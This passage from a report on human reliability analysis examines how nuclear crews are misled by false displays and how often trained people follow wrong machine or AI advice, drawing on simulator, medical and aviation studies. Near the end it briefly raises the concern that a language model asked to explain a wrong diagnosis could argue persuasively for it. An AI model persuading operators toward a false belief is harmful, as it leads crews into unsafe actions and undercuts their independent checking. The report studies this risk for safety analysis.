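Without the extra branch, an analyst who uses the sound-information figure everywhere leaves the fault out, and one who uses 0.3 everywhere treats every accident as if its gauges had failed. Choosing a middle row because the gauges seldom fail, such as 0.01 for slightly unreliable information, confuses how often a fault occurs with how strongly it misleads. If the fault occurs in one accident in 1,000, its average contribution to errors of understanding is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, about a thirtieth of 0.01.

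The missing term causes less trouble in the work NRC staff designed IDHEAS-ECA for. If inspectors find that a gauge was stuck for three months, the probability of the fault during those months is 1, and the analyst can apply the 0.3 directly. The missing term becomes a problem when someone uses the same method to predict the risk of a plant with no known gauge faults.

Analysts searching for deviations also have to find the misleading scenario. IDHEAS-ECA's list of questions for describing a scenario includes one about information that could mislead people into a wrong diagnosis. Its guidance on errors of commission is less helpful. Under that guidance, an analyst should look for a rational reason why a well-meaning crew would disable something it needs. The two common situations it lists are competing goals and a crew that does not understand the system or cannot fully judge the consequences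 of its action. A crew that stops injection because a false level reading meets the procedure's conditions fits neither very well, since it may understand the system perfectly and have only one goal. Elsewhere the guidance mentions automatic systems that a crew turns off because of an honest but incorrect belief, so a careful analyst could still find the case.

### Review, revision and use

The 2022 edition of IDHEAS-ECA followed several rounds of comment on the 2020 edition and its successor. Xing and colleagues thank John Stetkar for an in-depth review, three peer reviewers whose comments they say improved the report, and outside organisations that commented through a public docket. Some of the reviewers had contributed to the method or its sources. Stetkar co-authored the 1988 paper from which the time calculation comes, and one peer reviewer, Michelle Kichline, had written the IDHEAS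 guidance on dependency with two of the method's developers. Such reviewers are well placed to find mistakes, but their review is not an independent test of the method.

IDHEAS gives its base probabilities as single numbers without uncertainty ranges, so an analyst cannot tell from the table whether 0.3 means "between 0.2 and 0.4" or "between 0.05 and 0.8". It also acknowledges that factors can interact in ways its formula does not capture. Where there was evidence that a condition harms performance but it could not be converted into an error rate, IDHEAS uses a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 as a placeholder.

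Reported experience with the method is limited. In 2019 the NRC held a workshop in which six analysts used the software to estimate error probabilities for emergency work with portable equipment. They skipped the earlier steps, in which analysts describe the scenario and identify the critical tasks. Xing and colleagues say that the workshop was neither verification nor validation, though it showed that people could operate the tables and software. In 2021 another six analysts applied the method and its dependency guidance to six examples.

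Skipping the scenario description is especially risky when a display may be wrong, because writing that description is how an analyst would discover the problem. The official worksheet does not help much. For actions in the main control room, it offers ready-made sentences stating that the interface has no effect because the design meets regulatory requirements, and that the instruments should be transparent to operators because of their training. An analyst in a hurry could fill in much of the form with these sentences without considering what a failed sensor would look like on the screen.

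The NRC nevertheless finds IDHEAS-ECA acceptable for supporting regulatory decisions that use risk estimates. In its 2021 report on the general method, the NRC had listed validation of the underlying probability model among the areas that needed further research. Regulators often have to use the best method available before anyone has tested it fully, so the NRC's acceptance is not evidence that the 0.3 is accurate.

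NRC staff plan to update the numbers as more data arrive, especially from simulator training, where the SACADA database records whether crews perform each task satisfactorily. They propose using Bayesian methods, which combine an earlier estimate with new observations, weighting each. Suppose the present estimate of 0.3 were given the same weight as observations of ten crews, three of which failed. Adding the ten crews with the stuck level gauges, seven of which failed, would give ten failures in 20, or 0.5. The workload in that test would justify a smaller change, but even one modest experiment could change the estimate considerably.

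## Do the methods' predictions match what crews do in simulators?

Two large studies have compared the predictions of HRA methods with the performance of licensed crews. In both, analysts were fairly good at picking out the hardest tasks but tended to underestimate how often crews would fail at them. ATHEANA's analysts described the crews' difficulties much better than they estimated probabilities. There is less evidence on IDHEAS, because the pilot test of its at-power version produced no probabilities.

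### Tube ruptures at Halden

The larger study used a research simulator of a pressurised-water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reports what happened when crews faced a steam generator tube rupture. In this accident, radioactive water leaks from the primary circuit into the secondary circuit and can escape to the atmosphere. The crew has to find and isolate the damaged steam generator, cool the primary circuit, lower its pressure to slow the leak, and then stop safety injection.

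Fourteen crews from one plant, each with a supervisor and two reactor operators, ran the scenarios in autumn 2006. They prepared for about eight hours because their own control rooms had conventional panels and Halden's had screens. Teams from regulators, industry and research institutes then produced 14 sets of predictions without seeing the results. The teams worked mainly from written information, since they could not watch or interview the crews. For the tasks after isolation, they could revise their predictions after Halden staff told them more about the crews.

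The organisers told the teams which failures to assess, so the study did not test ATHEANA's most distinctive feature, its search for misleading scenarios.

| Task | Crews that failed, simple rupture | Crews that failed, complex rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the primary circuit | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower its pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
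| Stop safety injection | 0 of 14 | Not assessed |
| Isolate a leaking relief valve that reads "open" | Not included | 0 of 7 |
| Isolate a leaking relief valve that reads "closed" | Not included | 7 of 7 |

In the simple version, radiation alarms revealed the leak almost at once. In the complex version, a steam line broke at nearly the same time as the tube, and the radiation indications of the leak failed. Crews checked for radiation, as the emergency procedure required, and found none. Some crews noticed that the level in one steam generator was diverging from the others, but they continued with the procedure because the radiation check was normal. Most crews eventually diagnosed the leak from the rising level. IDHEAS distinguishes missing information from misleading information, but in this scenario the missing radiation signal affected crews much as a false one would have.

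All 14 crews eventually isolated the steam generator, so the count of seven failures depends on the 25-minute limit. Two crews met the limit with less than half a minute to spare, so a limit of 24.5 minutes would have produced nine failures. A limit of 30 minutes would have produced only three.

### The relief valve that read closed

Later in the complex version, crews opened the pressuriser's relief valve to lower the pressure. When they tried to close it, the valve stayed slightly open and let through about 6 per cent of its flow. Seven crews saw a true "open" indication, while the other seven saw a false "closed" one, as the Three Mile Island crew had. A crew failed if it did not order the block valve shut within five minutes.

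The crews with the true indication took 50 seconds on average, and the slowest took just under three minutes. None of the crews with the false indication met the limit. If the indication had made no difference and seven of the 14 crews would have failed anyway, the chance of all seven being in the false-indication group would be 1 in 3,432. This is unusually direct evidence that a wrong display changes what crews do, because the leak was the same for both groups.

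Other signs of the leak were weak at first. Safety injection made up for the lost water, so the pressure was steady or rising slowly when most crews checked it. It should have risen quickly, but the crews attributed the difference to the ongoing cooling. An alarm from the tank that collects the valve's discharge had already cleared. A note in the procedure advised crews to check that tank, but it came eight steps before the step for using the valve, and few crews used the note.

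Two of the seven crews also missed the procedure's check for a leaking relief valve. The procedure has nearly identical steps for lowering the pressure with sprays and with the relief valve, but only the relief-valve step leads to the check. Several crews opened the valve while still on the spray step, which directs crews past the check.

The seven failures varied in seriousness. One crew ordered the block valve shut 53 seconds late, and three others took between 18 and 33 minutes. The other three never ordered it shut, but two of them recognised that the primary circuit was leaking and moved to the right procedure. The third had still not understood the problem when the session ended, about 41 minutes after the leak began. Bye and colleagues point out that clear signs of a leak appeared only after the five minutes had passed. The result shows that a false indication can stop every crew from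 acting quickly, but it doesn't show that every crew would stay misled.

### What the analysts predicted

Two teams used the same method, a simplified NRC procedure called ASEP, to predict how often crews would fail with the false "closed" indication. A team from the National Autonomous University of Mexico estimated 0.025, and a team from the NRC estimated 0.991, about 40 times as high. The Mexican team assumed that a crew already in the right procedure would have nothing left to diagnose. They also estimated a probability of only 0.037 that a crew would fail to isolate the steam generator in the complex version, where half the crews failed. A team from the Electric Power Research Institute, using another method, assumed that every crew with the false valve indication would fail.

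Estimates for a single task differed by up to a factor of about 100, even after Bye and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest. No method's estimates were consistently high or low. Taken together, the predictions ranked the four hardest tasks correctly, but many were far too low for the two hardest.

Nearly all the predictions for the easier tasks were statistically compatible with the results. This is weak support, because small samples are compatible with a wide range of failure probabilities. When no crew failed, that range spanned a factor of about 1,000, according to Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016) in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*.

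### ATHEANA's descriptions and numbers

Two of ATHEANA's developers and two people with plant operations experience made the method's predictions. They foresaw several routes that crews took through the procedures when the radiation signals were missing. They also recognised what would make the false valve indication dangerous. But they expected other indications to help crews discover the leak, so they estimated too low a probability of failure.

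In other cases, the analysts described a problem correctly but left it out of the calculation. They wrote that cooling the primary circuit might take too long because crews would wait for work outside the control room or have trouble with the automatic isolation of the steam lines. They judged these delays unlikely to matter and based their estimate on slips, such as misreading a table. Both delays occurred, and one crew exceeded the 15-minute limit by ten seconds after the steam lines isolated automatically.

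For lowering the pressure, the team estimated a failure probability of 0.00034 in the simple version and 0.0004 in the complex one. Two of the 14 crews failed in the complex version. If 0.0004 were right, two or more failures among 14 crews would occur about once in 70,000 experiments. Both failures were mild, with one crew taking 86 seconds too long and the other finishing about 4 bar above the target pressure. Neither would necessarily count as a failure in a PRA, which deals with damage to the plant, so the estimates may be less wrong for a PRA than this comparison suggests.

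Some estimates were too high. The team assumed that the reactor would not trip automatically during the first ten minutes of the simple rupture, and that crews would trip it by hand too late. It therefore greatly overestimated the chance that they would fail to isolate the steam generator in time. The team also expected crews who saw the relief valve open to hesitate to close the block valve in case it stuck shut, but five of the seven closed it within 30 seconds.

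Four of ATHEANA's nine estimates fell outside the statistical limits. Bye and colleagues rated the method's qualitative predictions good and its quantitative performance moderately poor. They could not trace how the experts had turned their reasons into numbers, and thought another group might have produced very different numbers. The 1998 peer review had similarly suggested that the method's main value lies in exploring how failures occur. But the test was somewhat unfair to ATHEANA, because NRC's procedure relies on people who know the plant, preferably its own trainers, and this team had none.

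### Crews that failed and then recovered

The Halden study also included losses of feedwater. In the test with stuck level gauges, seven of ten crews started feed and bleed only after the steam generators had run dry. None of the ten started it that late in the simple version, which had no false gauges. All 14 crews took part, but simulator problems left only ten sets of results. Nearly all the analysts recognised that the version with false gauges was hard, giving it a failure probability above 0.1, but many of their estimates were still too low.

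The seven crews that failed all started feed and bleed within the next 25 minutes. Many analysts had predicted a much higher chance of failure at this second stage, partly because some methods assume that one failure makes another more likely. Liao, Forester and colleagues suggest that missing the first deadline may instead have made these crews less likely to fail again, since they acted soon afterward. At Oconee, however, a crew that had explained away one cue went on to explain away the next, so the same rule about dependence would not fit both cases.

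### The American study

The later US HRA Empirical Study used four crews at an American plant, on a full training simulator. Nine teams of analysts made predictions. The results were:

- All four crews failed to protect the seals of the main coolant pumps after losing their cooling water. The crews had to stop the pumps and start a backup supply while a failed electrical panel was setting off many other alarms.
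- Three of four failed to isolate a ruptured steam generator in time. Feedwater flowing into it could hide the leak, and there was at first no radiation signal.
- None of four failed to start feed and bleed when a flow reading falsely showed that auxiliary feedwater was reaching the steam generators.
- None of three failed to handle a simple tube rupture.

The false flow reading is the closest match to the false valve indication at Halden, but all four crews overcame it. A recirculation valve had been left open, so the pump ran and showed full flow while the water never reached the steam generators. The falling water levels in the steam generators contradicted the reading, and the crews had 45 minutes to respond. The Halden crews had five minutes and little evidence that the indication was wrong. Time and good contrary evidence probably explain much of the difference, but four successes are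 too few to show that this false reading is harmless. Even if half of all crews would fail, four crews would all succeed one time in 16.

As at Halden, analysts tended to underestimate the difficulty of the hardest tasks. ATHEANA and every other method except ASEP seem to have given too low a probability of failure for the pump-seal task. For most tasks, the teams' estimates differed by a factor of 10 to 30. The teams all agreed that the simple rupture was the easiest task, but their probabilities for it differed by a factor of about 1,000.

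This study had two or three teams for each method, so it also gives some evidence on whether analysts using the same method agree. The ATHEANA teams were somewhat more consistent with each other than the SPAR-H teams. However, the sample is small, and teams that agree may be making the same mistake.

### Tests of IDHEAS

Liao (2015), in *Insights from Pilot Testing of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, applied a draft of the at-power version to the three scenarios and five failures from the US study. The expert panel had not yet supplied all the error probabilities, so the test covered only the qualitative analysis. Liao was the only analyst and had also worked on the US study, so the test could not measure agreement between analysts and its predictions were not blind.

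Liao found that the method produced a detailed account of the scenario, because the analyst has to build a timeline and describe how the crew would succeed. Each probability would be easy to trace to the analyst's answers. The drawbacks were that the method took effort and some questions still depended on subjective judgement. Liao expected firmer conclusions from a larger test with more analysts. Results presented in 2016 were still preliminary and did not cover uncertainty about time or dependence between actions.

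Liao defends the method partly by arguing that people behave in much the same way in similar circumstances, so differences in behaviour come from differences in circumstances. At Halden, crews from the same plant began the complex rupture under the same conditions but took between 20 and 45 minutes to isolate the steam generator. Leadership and communication explained some of this variation. An analyst could count these as circumstances too, but would seldom know in advance which crew would be on shift.

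The Halden results also allow a rough check on the 0.3 that IDHEAS-ECA assigns to misleading information. If each crew had a 0.3 chance of failing, all seven crews with the false valve indication would fail in only about one in 4,600 experiments. This does not refute the 0.3, because IDHEAS also has a term for running out of time. An analyst who knew that clear signs of the leak would take more than five minutes to appear could have predicted almost certain failure from that term alone, while an analyst who overlooked the timing would have predicted a failure probability that was far too low. The test with the stuck level gauges is not an independent check, because it was part of the evidence behind the method.

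### How far the results apply to real plants

Simulator studies are a good way to learn how crews fail. An analyst could read the Halden procedure many times without noticing that the step for sprays would lead crews past the check for a leaking valve. The studies also support a rough ranking of tasks by difficulty, based on near misses and visible struggles as well as failures. Bye and colleagues do not claim that the results directly validate error probabilities. There were at most 14 crews, and some time limits were fairly arbitrary.

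The conditions also differed from those in a plant. Every scenario in the Halden experiment was an accident, so the crews had good reason to expect trouble. An operator on a quiet night shift might take longer to notice a problem. But a real crew could get help that was missing at Halden, where one expert played the field operators, the safety engineer and the plant's management over the telephone. Outsiders helped end the errors at Three Mile Island and Crystal River, so the simulator may have made recovery harder than it would be in a plant. These differences affect the failure rates in opposite directions, and there is no simple way to adjust for them.

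Watkins, Grasso and colleagues explain in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that real operators are hard to study in full scenarios because they can succeed in many ways. In some of the NRC's own, more controlled experiments, a member of the research team therefore plays the senior operator so that all participants have a similar experience. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of one factor, but it removes much of the variation in leadership and teamwork that mattered at Halden.

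None of the scenarios included machine-learning software that suggested a diagnosis. The written procedure was the closest thing the crews had to an adviser, and some followed it even when they knew it didn't fit the situation. About 15 minutes after the relief valve stuck, one Halden crew concluded that the primary circuit was leaking. Some 15 minutes later, its supervisor decided to change procedures but waited for conditions to worsen enough to meet the written criterion exactly. Operators train on these procedures for years and are expected to follow them, so the crews' behavior is weak evidence of how they would treat advice from software.

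## How often do people follow a wrong recommendation from a machine?

Doctors, pilots and other trained people often follow wrong advice from a machine, but the measured rates vary widely. In two medical studies, wrong advice added about 10 percentage points to the error rate. In a flight simulator, an inaccurate display added more than 50 points. None of the rates in this section comes from a nuclear control room. Nuclear and process-control experiments have mostly tested whether support systems help when they work properly.

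### Nuclear and process-control experiments

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest recent experiments, which used a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, were split into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms. The second had ranked alarms, the third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI system that suggested actions. Every group faced the same three faults. The hardest fault set off a flood of alarms and required the operator to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

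In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared groups with and without AI decision support, with 47 participants in total. Those who had the AI performed better and reported a lower workload. The paper is less clear about whether the AI helped them understand what the plant was doing, since the abstract reports better awareness but the introduction warns of possibly reduced awareness and over-reliance. The groups differed in the kind of support they had, not in whether the advice was right, so the comparison cannot show how often participants would have followed a wrong suggestion.

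*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) includes the researchers' notes from the sessions. Many participants with the AI preferred the on-screen procedures. Some used the AI only when they had no time to work through a procedure, and several did not notice its suggestions at first. Participants stopped using the AI when it seemed to conflict with the procedure. That habit would protect a plant from wrong advice that contradicts a procedure, but it would also lead operators to discard correct advice. Sometimes there was no real conflict, and the AI only seemed to contradict the procedure because participants were trying to follow two overlapping sets of instructions at once.

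Two recent nuclear experiments varied how much the machine did, but not whether it was right. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. Results were best when the machine acted with the operator's consent or when automation was high. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, novices ran an emergency procedure either by approving the automation's actions or by stepping in only when necessary. They felt more time pressure when they stepped in only when necessary.

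Evidence that correct advice helps is much older. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a 1991 experiment at Halden in which nuclear operators diagnosed faults better with an expert system. Abbas and colleagues also summarise a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right abnormal procedure for a nuclear plant. A support system reduced their errors by 25 per cent.

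Researchers at Halden have begun to study what happens when automation fails. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists misleading operator support among automation failures and describes a small simulator for testing operators one at a time. The programme for IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2025) lists a second experiment in that laboratory. Skraaning's example scenario concerns automatic systems that hide faults or work against each other, which is a broader problem than bad advice.

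There is even less evidence about language models. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and concluded that nobody had yet studied trust in language models under the particular risks of nuclear operation. Their own experiments were still under way.

### Measuring the effect of wrong advice

Researchers use the word "over-reliance" for different quantities. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The paper defines over-reliance as the fraction of wrong AI answers that people switched to, counting only cases where the two answers initially differed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) defines it as the fraction of questions that people got wrong when the AI was also wrong, which includes mistakes they would have made anyway. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*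 (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, measures only how willing people said they were to rely on the system in later decisions.

A reliability analyst needs two error rates for the same cases. Call the rate without advice e₀ and the rate with wrong advice e₁. The second is the human error probability for the branch of the PRA in which the recommendation is wrong. If nobody who would have been wrong without advice becomes right because of it, the share of otherwise correct people whom the advice misled is

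m = (e₁ − e₀) ÷ (1 − e₀)

If wrong advice raises the error rate from 0.2 to 0.6, it has misled at least half of the people who would otherwise have been right. This share, m, is a minimum because the advice may also prompt some people who would have been wrong to think again and find the correct answer.

This calculation is useful because e₀ depends heavily on how hard the task is. A student and a licensed operator may have very different error rates when working alone but be equally easy to mislead, or the reverse.

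### Evidence from medicine, aviation and teaching

Medicine has the most controlled studies. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review for a nuclear-risk conference, summarises a randomised study in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. Compared with working without AI, an accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also gave explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant difference.

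On these figures, the AI would cause as many errors as it prevented if it gave biased advice in roughly 20 to 28 per cent of cases. A tool that is wrong less often than that could improve average accuracy while still misleading people whenever it fails. Average accuracy is a poor guide for a nuclear plant because the few cases with wrong advice might be the ones that damage the core.

Stein also describes an experiment in which junior doctors read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent when researchers deliberately made the computer's interpretations wrong, so the wrong advice led doctors to misread at least 16 per cent of the recordings they would otherwise have read correctly.

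In several clinical studies covered by the review, doctors changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after consulting a computer in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. If those cases include consultations in which the advice was right, the rate for wrong advice must be higher. For example, if doctors reversed a correct answer in 8 per cent of all consultations, always after wrong advice, and a quarter of the advice was wrong, then they reversed a correct answer in 32 per cent of the cases with wrong advice.

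Stein reports simulator studies in which pilots followed automated recommendations that contradicted both their own earlier assessments and other available evidence. Some pilots had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did so in the simulator. Stein does not report what fraction did, so an analyst cannot use the result as a probability. The result does cast doubt on any estimate based on asking operators what they would do, including questionnaires about intended reliance and, to some extent, ATHEANA's expert panels.

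In the icing experiment in IDHEAS-DATA, early buffet occurred in 20.6 per cent of cases without a status display, 7.9 per cent with an accurate display and 73.6 per cent with an inaccurate one. The last figure probably covers only the 30 per cent of cases in which the display was wrong. A figure for accurate and inaccurate displays together could hardly exceed 36 per cent, even if every wrong display had led to buffet. The experiment measured how the flight went, not whether the pilot accepted the display, so the figure is usable but indirect evidence of how often pilots follow a wrong display.

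The newest figures detailed enough to tabulate come from *AI Knows Best?*, in which tutors and lay people recruited online judged tutoring questions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, tutors gave a wrong answer 66 per cent of the time and lay people 75.5 per cent. People without AI made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

The table gives the available error rates. It also includes the IDHEAS-DATA experiment on monitoring with an automated aid.

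| Setting and people | Error rate without advice | Error rate with wrong advice | Minimum share misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: clinicians, biased AI | e₀ | e₀ + 0.113 | More than 0.11 |
| Medicine: clinicians, biased AI with explanations | e₀ | e₀ + 0.091 | More than 0.09 |
| Medicine: junior doctors reading electrocardiograms | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Aviation: pilots in icing, wrong status display | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
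| Laboratory: people monitoring with an aid that missed the target | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Teaching: tutors, wrong AI label | Significantly lower than with the label | 0.66 | Less than 0.66 |
| Teaching: lay people, wrong AI label | Significantly lower than with the label | 0.76 | Less than 0.76 |

The pilots may have been easier to mislead than the doctors because they had to act quickly and had little other information, whereas the doctors could examine the patient's case or the recording. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

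### Reliability, expertise, workload and checking

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises an experiment in which people noticed more automation failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong, and the researchers thought seeing this record had probably increased their reliance.

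Researchers need frequent machine errors to get enough data from an experiment. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 physicians and advanced practice providers handled 12 simulated emergencies. They had no support system in three of them, a system that gave only information in three, and one that also gave recommendations in six. The researchers set the system's accuracy at 75 per cent, or about one error in every four uses, and told participants that it could make mistakes. If a control-room system were wrong once in 100 uses and a crew consulted it once a month, the crew would go about eight years between errors on average. Stein expects the most serious failures of a highly accurate aid to come after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

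*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that people relied more on wrong advice as a session went on. The sessions were long and tiring, so fatigue may explain part of the increase.

Expertise seems to help a little. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors resisted wrong labels about 10 percentage points more often than lay people, but the groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave its reasoning in text without highlighting the relevant passages. Stein's review also finds that experts are less vulnerable than novices but still make the same kinds of error.

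Effort may not be enough to catch wrong AI advice, as a recent nursing study illustrates. Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025) reports that the study involved 450 nursing students, 12 licensed nurses and ten past patient cases. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers wrote that participants could not reliably tell when the AI's predictions were right or wrong. They did not think that participants had been lazy or had consciously left the decision to the machine. With so few licensed nurses, the study provides little evidence about the effect of experience.

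A heavy workload makes checking less likely. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch a support system's errors when the system is generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and near the end of a shift. A tired crew handling many alarms would meet at least two of these conditions. The chemical-plant participants who turned to the AI when they ran short of time also had the least time to check it.

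Recommendations are also hardest to check when the problem itself is hard. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* explains that a recommendation does little to improve the understanding of someone who is very unsure of the answer, so that person has little choice but to accept it. The pilots interviewed for the paper said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Operators who agree with them would need a quick way to decide which recommendations to check.

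Some designs may help. In *Engaging with AI*, people were better at judging the AI's advice when it displayed its confidence, and also when it displayed questions that made them reflect on its suggestions. A confidence display helps only if confidence is low when the answer is wrong. A machine-learning system can show high confidence in a wrong answer when the situation is unlike those in its training data, and the display would then encourage the crew to accept the error.

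Written explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation from a language model makes people less likely to work out an alternative. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) adds to this concern. It found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

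Those results concern opinions and donations, so they do not show how often a crew would accept a plant diagnosis. Operators can check a diagnosis against pressures, levels and flows, and a support system would presumably not be built to persuade. But the finding matters if the crew can question the system in conversation, because a language model asked to explain a wrong diagnosis might argue for it convincingly. The crew would learn more by reading an independent instrument.

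### Would a trained crew do the same?

These rates may be too high for a control room. Nuclear crews train together, follow written procedures and check each other's work, while many of the experiments tested individuals without these protections. Licensed operators are also much better than students at the kind of task for which a crew would want advice. In *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) compared error probabilities from three groups. For identifying the plant's overall status, the estimates were 0.31 for students, 0.016 for operators on a simplified simulator, and 0.008 for licensed crews on full simulators. For simple actions such as closing a valve, students did about as well as the crews.

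Park and colleagues also found that students on another simplified simulator were about four times as likely to make an error in tasks that used automation as in manual ones. The operators showed no statistically significant difference between the two. These tasks involved automatic controls rather than advice, but the result suggests that students' behaviour should not be applied directly to operators.

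Studies in realistic simulators have raised broader doubts about laboratory findings. According to the "lumberjack" model, more automation improves routine performance but makes people do worse when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators on a full nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. In an earlier exchange, they had drawn on twenty years of simulator studies to question how well such models predict behaviour in complex work.

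Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the model properly. As their title indicates, the degree of automation (DOA) had no effect. If more automation did not help the operators when it worked, there was little reason to expect it to hurt them more when it failed. Neither side's argument shows how operators respond to wrong advice, because a crew can perform well with automatic controls and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

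Procedures offer some protection, because the chemical-plant participants abandoned advice that seemed to conflict with the procedures. But a system like Cho and Lee's would help the crew decide which abnormal procedure to enter. A wrong diagnosis would lead them to a genuine procedure for a different event, and they might see no conflict until a step did not match the plant's condition. The symptom-based emergency procedures should protect crews better. Procedures help less in events that their writers did not foresee. Andersen (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, re-examined five licensed crews in such situations because researchers knew little about how operators make decisions in them.

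Working in a crew seems to help people correct errors in gathering and reporting information, such as a misread gauge, more than errors in planning a response. In Park and colleagues' data from digital control rooms, crews corrected 15 of their 27 errors in gathering and reporting information. Single operators on the more complex of two simplified simulators corrected one of 12. Crews corrected 40 of 146 planning errors (27 per cent), about the same rate as single operators on the simpler simulator, who corrected five of 18 (28 per cent). The crews faced more complicated tasks, so these figures may understate the value of teamwork.

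Crew members may also be wrong for the same reason. If everyone can see the recommendation, a supervisor who agrees with an operator has not necessarily made a separate diagnosis. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Although the experiment did not test wrong recommendations, its result weakens the assumption that adding people will solve the problem.

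Stein recounts that in 2003, despite their training and rank, operators in US Army Patriot missile units acted on wrong automatic classifications and fired on two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the errors to training that had not emphasised independent checks enough. An error rate cannot be calculated from two accidents, and the operators had far less time than most control-room crews would have. Stein also reports evidence that people make fewer such errors when they feel personally accountable for the decision, and that pilots do better after training with deliberate automation failures than after a mere warning.

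A rough estimate of a licensed crew's error probability depends heavily on whether the borrowed rates apply. Suppose the crew has a 0.008 chance of misidentifying the plant's condition without advice. If wrong advice misled the crew as often as it did the junior doctors, the error probability would rise to about 0.16. At the rate from the icing simulator, it would be 0.67. The crew's skill hardly affects either result, because almost all the errors now come from the advice. If crews then corrected these errors as often as they corrected planning errors in Park and colleagues' data, the range would fall only to about 0.12 to 0.49. Even that may overstate recovery, since the doctors and pilots had already had a chance to correct themselves. To justify a much lower estimate, an analyst would need evidence that licensed crews are harder to mislead, which their low error rate without advice does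 not provide.

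## Is a plausible but wrong machine-learning recommendation the same hazard as a wrong display?

A wrong recommendation and a wrong display are much the same hazard for the crew, because in both cases operators act sensibly on a false belief about the plant. They differ for the analyst because a sensor often fails for reasons unrelated to the accident, whereas an unusual accident can itself cause a machine-learning model to give the wrong answer. The crew will probably find that accident hard to diagnose too. ATHEANA and IDHEAS can represent much of this, but an analyst who applies them in the usual way could badly underestimate the risk or omit it.

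### Displays that already contain conclusions

A crew deciding whether to stop safety injection needs to know the subcooling margin, which is how far the primary water is below its boiling point. A computer calculates this margin, which no sensor measures directly, by subtracting the measured temperature from the boiling point at the measured pressure. Suppose the water is at 286 °C and the true pressure is 7 megapascals, so the water is about to boil. If the pressure sensor wrongly reads 10 megapascals, where the boiling point is 311 °C, the display will show a comfortable margin of 25 degrees.

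NRC uses the subcooling margin as an example of an indication that depends on other instruments. Software that displayed "You may stop injection" would go only one step further. Besides faulty gauges, NRC's tables for ATHEANA include algorithms that give the "wrong information or story" because of how the plant is behaving, and the "inherent limitations of predictions". They also include readings that people have to interpret or work out by hand, as happened during a shutdown at Prairie Island 2. NRC wrote these entries in 2000 without machine learning in mind, but a wrong diagnosis from a trained model fits the ones on algorithms and predictions quite well.

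Wrong advice also meets the 2007 definition of an error-forcing context, which requires only that the conditions make unsafe actions more likely. The experiments with doctors and pilots strongly suggest that wrong advice does this. Two pages in an online wiki on AI in nuclear operations, *ATHEANA* and *Report 5*, propose treating AI advice as a new category of error-forcing context, in which the recommendation makes the wrong action look correct. *Report 5* calls its figures illustrative and says that no data from nuclear evaluations of AI existed as of April 2026, so the proposal is an argument about classification rather than an empirical finding.

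Bye (2026) argues more broadly in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that analysts can go on using most modern HRA methods, because these methods start from the human. He accepts that digital equipment and automation can create new ways for people to fail, but doubts that AI will add any beyond those. He thinks the human's role in relation to the technology matters, not how engineers have built it.

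This is persuasive for the part of the calculation that concerns people, because an operator who accepts a false diagnosis may behave the same way whether it came from a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a colleague. But the analyst also has to know how often the diagnosis will be false and in which accidents, and both depend on how the system works.

### Starting from the answer

IDHEAS-ECA divides understanding into five steps. People select data, choose or adapt a mental model, combine the two into a picture of the situation, check and revise that picture, and pass on the result. A crew with one false gauge still goes through all five steps. Its other readings are correct and may contradict the false one when the crew combines the data with its mental model.

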